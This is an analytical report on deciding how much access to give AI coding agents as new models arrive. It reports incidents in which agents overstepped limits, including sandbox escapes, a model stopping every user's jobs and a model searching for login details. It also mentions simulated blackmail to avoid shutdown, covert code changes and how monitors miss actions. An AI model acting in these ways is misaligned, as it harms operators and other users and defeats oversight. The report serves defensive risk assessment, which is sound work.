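OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier despite its Critical rating for hacking. A likely reason for the different treatment is that a company can withhold a hacking ability from most users by having a classifier block requests to write an attack program. Blocking requests doesn't prevent overstepping, because a model may overstep during almost any task and the original request looks harmless. Until training fixes the behaviour, the developer can only contain the agent or withhold the model.

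Developers sometimes release a model despite bad behaviour. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that misaligned models cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", because the incidents had made the company less certain. It released the model anyway but kept Mythos access limited to vetted users.

Both companies also slowed work on unreleased models. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new version of its Preparedness Framework. It later reported that it had restarted the run on 28 August.

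When Anthropic went public on 19 November, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems are safe (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). On 30 November, he announced a delay, which news outlets described differently. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that it moved the start of pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January.

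If Anthropic postponed only the training of its next model, it could still release models it has already trained, so a company that uses an alias for the newest model could still get a new one during the delay. If Anthropic paused general releases, that company should keep the same model for longer.

Mathur adds that, according to Amodei, no safety or security incident prompted the decision. The company wanted to protect its weights better and improve alignment before it started the next model, and it moved more than 100 additional employees to this work. Its staff had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

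These pauses were voluntary, and each company decided when its own had achieved enough. According to NPR, Anthropic warns investors in its share prospectus that its "safeguards or access regimes" may be inadequate and that people may get around them.

### What the user controls

A developer decides which models a customer can use and which requests its classifiers block, while the customer decides what the agent can access. Claude Code and Codex let users approve actions one by one, list commands that may run without approval, or leave some approvals to an automatic reviewer. Users can also choose which credentials the agent gets.

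Approving each action gives a person the most control, but it does not suit long tasks. The agents in two of Anthropic's incidents each took more than 1,800 actions. Approving 1,800 actions at five seconds each would take two and a half hours, and five seconds is too short to understand a complicated command.

An allow-list lets chosen commands run without approval, so the agent makes fewer requests. It works best for commands that can do little harm in any combination, such as those that read files in the project folder. A command that runs other programs is much riskier to list, because it lets the agent do anything those programs can do.

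Automatic review isn't subject to fatigue, but it can repeat the same mistake many times. In the 2026 break-ins, Claude Code's auto mode would have denied most of Mythos 5's actions but very few of the research model's. A safeguard's catch rate varies by model, so developers need to retest the safeguard at each release.

Separate credentials limit the damage when the other controls fail. If an agent has its own account that can read a database but not change it, the agent can't delete the data even if someone approves the deletion by mistake. The account also provides a separate record of the agent's actions, and an administrator can cancel it without locking out the programmer. This protection works only if the agent can't find credentials with broader permissions. That is a real concern because Mythos Preview searched a computer's running programs for users' login details during testing.

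Customers can also use some of Anthropic's rules for testers. Before a long unattended job, they can check that the task is possible, state the limits as instructions, and give the agent a way to stop and report a fault. These steps take little work compared with reviewing every action, and they address impossible tasks and unclear limits, both of which contributed to the break-ins.

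## When does a new model justify more access, and when less?

In April 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as the best-behaved model it had released and also as probably the riskiest. Its staff were already using the model widely, often with more access and less supervision than earlier models had, because it had proved so reliable. But Anthropic urged outside users not to deploy it where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

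Some people would give a model more access if it behaves better, while others would restrict access as models become more capable. A third group would base access on the task and its environment, regardless of the model. A fourth thinks ordinary security already keeps the risk low.

### A better-behaved model that carries more risk

The case for more access is that overstepping starts with a choice by the model, so people can spend less time supervising an agent that rarely makes that choice. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview showed less than half as much deceptive behaviour as Opus 4.6, and Anthropic widened its own use of the model as a result.

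*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a study of how people use Claude Code, also supports this position. Over three months, the longest stretches of unsupervised work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggested to Anthropic that existing models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. But the finding concerns how long agents can work usefully and does not measure how often they overstep.

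Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had resolved not to give Codex full access to his computer, but he changed his mind after two hours because the agent "seems to really do reasonable things", The Decoder reports. He worries that people will get used to failures that are rare but possibly catastrophic, which two hours of good behaviour cannot rule out.

A more able model may justify less access because each of its lapses can do more damage. Anthropic compares Mythos Preview to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would because clients hire experienced guides for harder climbs in more remote places. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, considers this admission one of the most important in the system card. Anthropic adds that more able models often choose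 methods an average user would not expect, so a casual check catches fewer problems.

In one early incident, a researcher asked a version of Mythos Preview to stop a single test job on a shared server. The model shut down similar jobs belonging to every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. An account that could control only that researcher's jobs would probably have prevented the damage, regardless of the model.

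### Rules that ignore the model

That incident illustrates the third position. An operator can list what a job requires and what a mistake could damage, but can only estimate a model's tendencies from tests. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) come closest to this view in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They tested ten coding models and found that all of them, including the best, depended heavily on outside checks, though they do not argue that every model should get the same access.

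Fixed rules have a weakness, because an environment that contains one model can fail to contain another. An outside tester found Mythos Preview highly capable of escaping from sandboxes through known flaws or configuration mistakes. In a harder test, the model found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software. Fixed rules are therefore safe only if the environment can contain the most capable model likely to run in it.

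Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech holds the fourth position. He told Engadget that even misbehaving agents will struggle against hardened devices, and he recommends familiar measures such as installing updates, isolating systems and using good passwords. Jamieson O'Reilly's complaint that Palisade's targets were undefended supports this view, as does Anthropic's belief that properly sealed test environments would have prevented all four of its incidents.

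Those incidents also show that a configuration mistake can be enough to remove the protection. Some newer models can get past even strong defences. GPT-6 Astra did so on AISI's practice network, and OpenAI's agents escaped from a sealed sandbox. Much ordinary security is also meant to keep outsiders out, but a company's own agent starts inside with valid credentials.

Chris Canal of EquiStamp is more worried than Bailey. He told Engadget that nobody has found a robust way to build safeguards into an open-weight model that would stop it from acting as a worm. Bailey's advice still applies, since hardened devices would resist an open-weight model too, but Canal's point means that organisations with poor security cannot rely on the model's safeguards to protect them.

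### A worked example with two models

Whether a new model's better behaviour outweighs its greater ability depends on how much each has changed. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses attempts and successes separately. The formula for harm per run also separates them, and it can be used to compare two models.

The two success rates in the table are the ones Air and colleagues measured for Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 in Palisade's self-replication test. The other figures are invented.

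| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Runs in which the agent tries something harmful | 2% (200) | 0.5% (50) |
| Success rate if nothing stops it | 6% | 81% |
| Attempts that would succeed | 12 | about 40 |
| Share of attempts that safeguards stop | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful runs | 6 | about 20 |

Model B attempts harmful actions a quarter as often as model A but causes harm more than three times as often. A company that compared only how often the models attempt them would give B more access and end up with more harm.

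The two models are equally risky when the chance of trying multiplied by the success rate is the same for both. Model B's success rate is 13.5 times higher (81 ÷ 6), so to be no riskier than model A, it would have to try in no more than about 0.15% of runs.

The factor is uncertain because Opus 4's 6% success rate is based on only two successes in 36 runs. If its true rate were 18%, the top of its interval, the factor would be 4.5, and if it were 1.5%, the factor would be 54. Model B's fourfold improvement in behaviour is less than even 4.5. The rates also come from agents that people had told to attack weak targets, so the factor will be different for other kinds of harm.

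The rule does not work when the old model never succeeded, as with GPT-5 in Palisade's test. The risk then rises unless the new model behaves perfectly, so an operator has to decide how many harmful runs it can accept.

Running the new model more often also increases the expected harm. If a company gives model B three times as many runs because of its good behaviour, the company can expect about 61 harmful runs, and the break-even factor rises to 40.5. All harmful runs in this example are assumed to be equally damaging, but a more able model may do more damage in each.

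Once a model has nearly mastered a harmful task, better behaviour in its successor can more easily offset any gain in skill. Model B's successor could raise the 81% success rate to 100% at most, so if it were about a fifth less likely to attempt this task, the risk from the task would not rise. The successor might also manage harder attacks that B could not, and each of those needs its own comparison.

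Better safeguards can reduce harm as much as better behaviour can. If safeguards stopped 85% of model B's attempts instead of half, B would cause about six harmful runs, the same as A. Improving safeguards is more practical for many companies, because they can change an agent's permissions but not its training.

The move from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 illustrates the rule. Anthropic's system card reports that the new model's hacking ability matched or exceeded the old one's in internal tests. In simulated everyday work, the share of runs in which the agent tried to leave its sandbox fell from 59% to 0%, enough to outweigh most rises in ability. In the security exercise, the rate of severe harm fell only from 82% to 33%, a factor of about 2.5. These results make a reasonable case for more access in ordinary programming, but a much weaker one in security work.

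### How little a clean test proves

A result of 0% in a test does not mean that the true rate is zero. If an agent oversteps in a share *p* of its runs, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* independent runs is:

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound comes out close to a simple formula:

*upper 95% bound ≈ 3 ÷ n*

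A model with no cases in 150 runs could therefore have a true rate of 2%, which is model A's rate in the example. Model B, at 0.5%, would show no cases in 150 runs 47% of the time. An evaluator would need about 2,000 runs with no cases to show that a new model tries in less than 0.15% of runs, the break-even rate.

Some important behaviour is rarer still. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos Preview, including earlier versions, it found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions (individual outputs from the model). Ruling out a rate of 0.01% would take about 30,000 completions with no such attempt. Because use was heavy, Anthropic still counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions.

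The formula also requires the runs to be independent and to resemble real work. If a tester repeats one scenario 150 times, the 2% bound applies only to that scenario.

Anthropic ran into these limits with Mythos Preview. It delayed staff use of the model as an agent for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen kinds of check, including a replay of a week of employees' coding requests. The team found no sign of hidden goals and recommended going ahead. The checks missed the most worrying behaviour, which Anthropic found later by monitoring the model's use.

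Anthropic gives several reasons why the checks fell short. The worst behaviour was rare and tended to appear in long sessions, which the automated tester could not imitate well. Only a small group had access to the model, so it was used for fewer kinds of task than it was later. The deadline was also short, so the team concentrated on blatant failures. Anthropic still considers the exercise worthwhile and plans to repeat it.

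Running a test more times does not help if it leaves out the situation that matters. Before Mythos 5's release, Anthropic rated its behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and better than every earlier Claude model's except Mythos Preview's. But in the security exercise Anthropic added after the break-ins, Mythos 5 did severe harm about twice as often as Opus 4.8.

### What an older model's record is worth

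A company that has run an older model for months without trouble may expect the same from its successor. Anthropic makes a version of this argument in its risk update. Its earlier models could not reliably hide dangerous goals, so if they had consistently pursued such goals, Anthropic would have expected to see warning signs. It saw none, which is some evidence that its way of building models does not tend to produce such goals.

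Anthropic gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview than for earlier models, because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was larger than those between previous releases. It was similarly cautious about its experiments in training models to misbehave deliberately, because they used the much less capable Sonnet 4 models. An older model's record is therefore least useful to operators after a jump in ability, when they most need guidance.

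The old model may also have a harmless record only because it was bad at causing harm. In the worked example, model A causes harm in about one run in 1,700. A team that ran it 500 times would have a 74% chance of seeing no harm, even though the agent would have attempted a harmful action about ten times. In 500 runs, model B would make only two or three attempts but would have a 64% chance of causing harm at least once. The team would have learned much more about model A from a log of failed and blocked attempts than from its harmless record.

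New models can also fail in new ways. In 2025, researchers reported that models in simulations would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. In 2026, Lynch and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, described four more kinds of failure, including covert changes to code and help with fraud. A company that tested its next model only for blackmail would have missed them.

A new harness can make a model's past behaviour a less reliable guide to what it will do, even if the model stays the same. Anthropic thought it had little reason to expect unknown bad tendencies in Mythos Preview, partly because it had studied real internal use. The main remaining risk it saw was that staff would start using the model differently, such as through a new harness that brought out behaviour nobody had seen.

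### Honest mistakes that build up

An agent can also do damage without exceeding its authority, by getting its work wrong. Anthropic leaves honest mistakes out of its risk update, so a low risk rating there does not mean a model is reliable.

Cuadron and Gupta measured how such mistakes accumulate. They used the histories of 140 open-source Python projects to build 280 chains of 20 programming requests each. Every request after the first builds on the code written for the earlier ones. An agent handled each request in a fresh conversation and submitted its work when it judged the task complete. Hidden tests then checked the code, but the agent never saw the results.

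The ten models completed 95% of individual requests on average, but only 51% of the chains, meaning that the finished project passed every hidden test. In 39% of the chains, the agent completed all 20 requests without breaking anything that had worked. A small, steady error rate would produce about the same result, since an agent that gets each request right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of getting 20 right in a row.

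Newer models did better. Opus 4.8 completed 39% of the chains, Opus 5 62%, and Opus 5.5 67%, the best result in the study. Opus 5.5 still left something broken in one project in three.

After a single undetected mistake, agents were also nearly three times as likely to fail the next request. Part of the increase came from harder requests, so Cuadron and Gupta gave the agents the same requests on the original developers' correct code. The failure rate was 9 to 19 percentage points lower with the correct code, which suggests that the broken code was also a cause.

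When their own code had passed the hidden tests, agents could build on it almost as well as on a person's code. The problem was that they could not tell when their code was wrong, and writing their own tests barely reduced the number of mistakes they missed.

Having a second model review the work did not solve this. The models correctly judged whether finished code was correct 53% of the time, little better than chance. The Claude models and three others accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while the GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

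A simple outside check did help. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to fix the problem. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%, although some of the repairs broke other things. In a separate comparison with two of the models, telling the agent once which tests had failed helped about as much as three rounds of telling it only that the work was wrong.

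The check does not have to be perfect. Wrongly rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the completion rate by at most two percentage points. A person who tries each new feature and reports what went wrong could therefore be useful without reading any code.

These results support limiting how many dependent requests an agent completes between checks. If each request succeeds 95% of the time, five in a row all succeed about 77% of the time and ten about 60%. The projects were all in Python and many were small, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. The study measured broken code rather than harm to other systems, but an agent with permission to publish its work can cause that harm by publishing broken code.

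### What wider access is worth

Restrictions also have drawbacks, though the evidence on them is thinner than the evidence on risk and comes mostly from Anthropic. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks inside Anthropic doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic's engineers got more done with less supervision, but the figures do not show that the reduced supervision caused the improvement, because the models also got better during those months.

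Security work offers the clearest example of a benefit. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software in about a month of testing. One of them could let an attacker crash any machine that ran the OpenBSD operating system and answered ordinary internet connections. If defenders can't use such a model, flaws stay in place until someone else finds them, possibly an attacker with a similar model.

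The size of the benefit is uncertain. Anthropic had not reported how many of the flaws had been confirmed by others, and 99% of them still needed attention, which matters because finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it. Defenders can also get much of this benefit without giving an agent access to live systems, because it can look for flaws in a copy of the code.

A developer can withhold a model altogether. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an internal model that appears more powerful than its best Mythos model and does not plan to release it. Customers then face no direct risk from the model but get none of its benefits, and any use inside the company still carries risk.

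Restrictions that are too tight can cause the behaviour they are meant to prevent. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview most often tried to get around a restriction when it lacked access that its task required, or when a fault or outage blocked it. If a task needs a database, giving the agent a read-only account for it is probably safer than giving it no account and leaving it to look for one.

People also tend to loosen controls that interrupt them. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, citing Anthropic's data, reports that users approve 93% of permission requests. New users auto-approve all requests in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. The high approval rate may only mean that most requests were harmless, but it also means that asking for permission rarely changed the outcome.

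Experienced users interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Interrupting works for mistakes that a person can notice and undo, but it is a poor safeguard against a deletion that takes a second.

Giving an agent access to its test results reduces risk. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents fixed many more of their mistakes when they learned that a check had failed. A company that cuts an agent off from its test results to keep it away from other systems may therefore make the agent's work less reliable.

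### What to recheck when the model changes

The table lists checks that follow from this evidence, with the best-supported ones first.

| What to recheck | Evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the sandbox is sealed and up to date | Mistakenly open connections made Anthropic's four incidents possible, and Mythos Preview could escape through known flaws | Strong |
| Whether something other than the agent tests its work | Cuadron and Gupta found that all ten models missed their own mistakes | Strong for small Python projects |
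| Whether monitors still catch harmful actions | Claude Code's auto mode would have denied 66% of one model's actions but only 7% of another's | Strong, though from few incidents |
| What the agent does when a task is impossible or access is missing | Mythos Preview's attempts to get around restrictions were most common in these situations | Good, mostly from Claude models |
| Permissions that were safe only because the old model could do little with them | Air and colleagues found a rise from 6% to 81% across Opus releases nine months apart | Moderate, because the targets were weak |
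| How the new model handles the company's own recent jobs | Anthropic's 24-hour trial included such a replay but missed the worst behaviour | Useful for common failures only |

These checks presuppose that the company knows the model has changed, which it may not if its settings use an alias.

There is much less evidence that some easier checks work. A good overall rating in a system card did not predict how Mythos 5 would behave in the security exercise. A second model's approval is nearly useless as the only check on finished code, and people who are asked to approve every command approve most of them.

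Actions that nobody can undo deserve separate treatment. Anthropic notes that reviewing an agent's work afterwards doesn't suit these actions, because the damage has already happened. A company can let a new model keep its predecessor's access to anything the company can restore from a backup, but require a person's approval for payments, permanent deletions and public releases. People are also more likely to read approval requests if they are rare.

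A company can most easily justify giving a new model more access when tests that resemble the job show that the model's willingness to misbehave has fallen by more than its ability has risen, and when the company can reverse the likely damage. Less access makes sense after a large jump in ability, even if the new model seems better behaved, because neither the old model's record nor a short test can show that the new model's behaviour has improved enough.

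Few companies can tell from their own experience whether a new model justifies more access. To show that its agent oversteps in fewer than one run in 1,000, a company would need about 3,000 clean runs. A team that makes 1,000 runs a year would need three years, and the developer would have replaced the model several times by then. Such a team has to rely mainly on limiting the damage a bad run can do.
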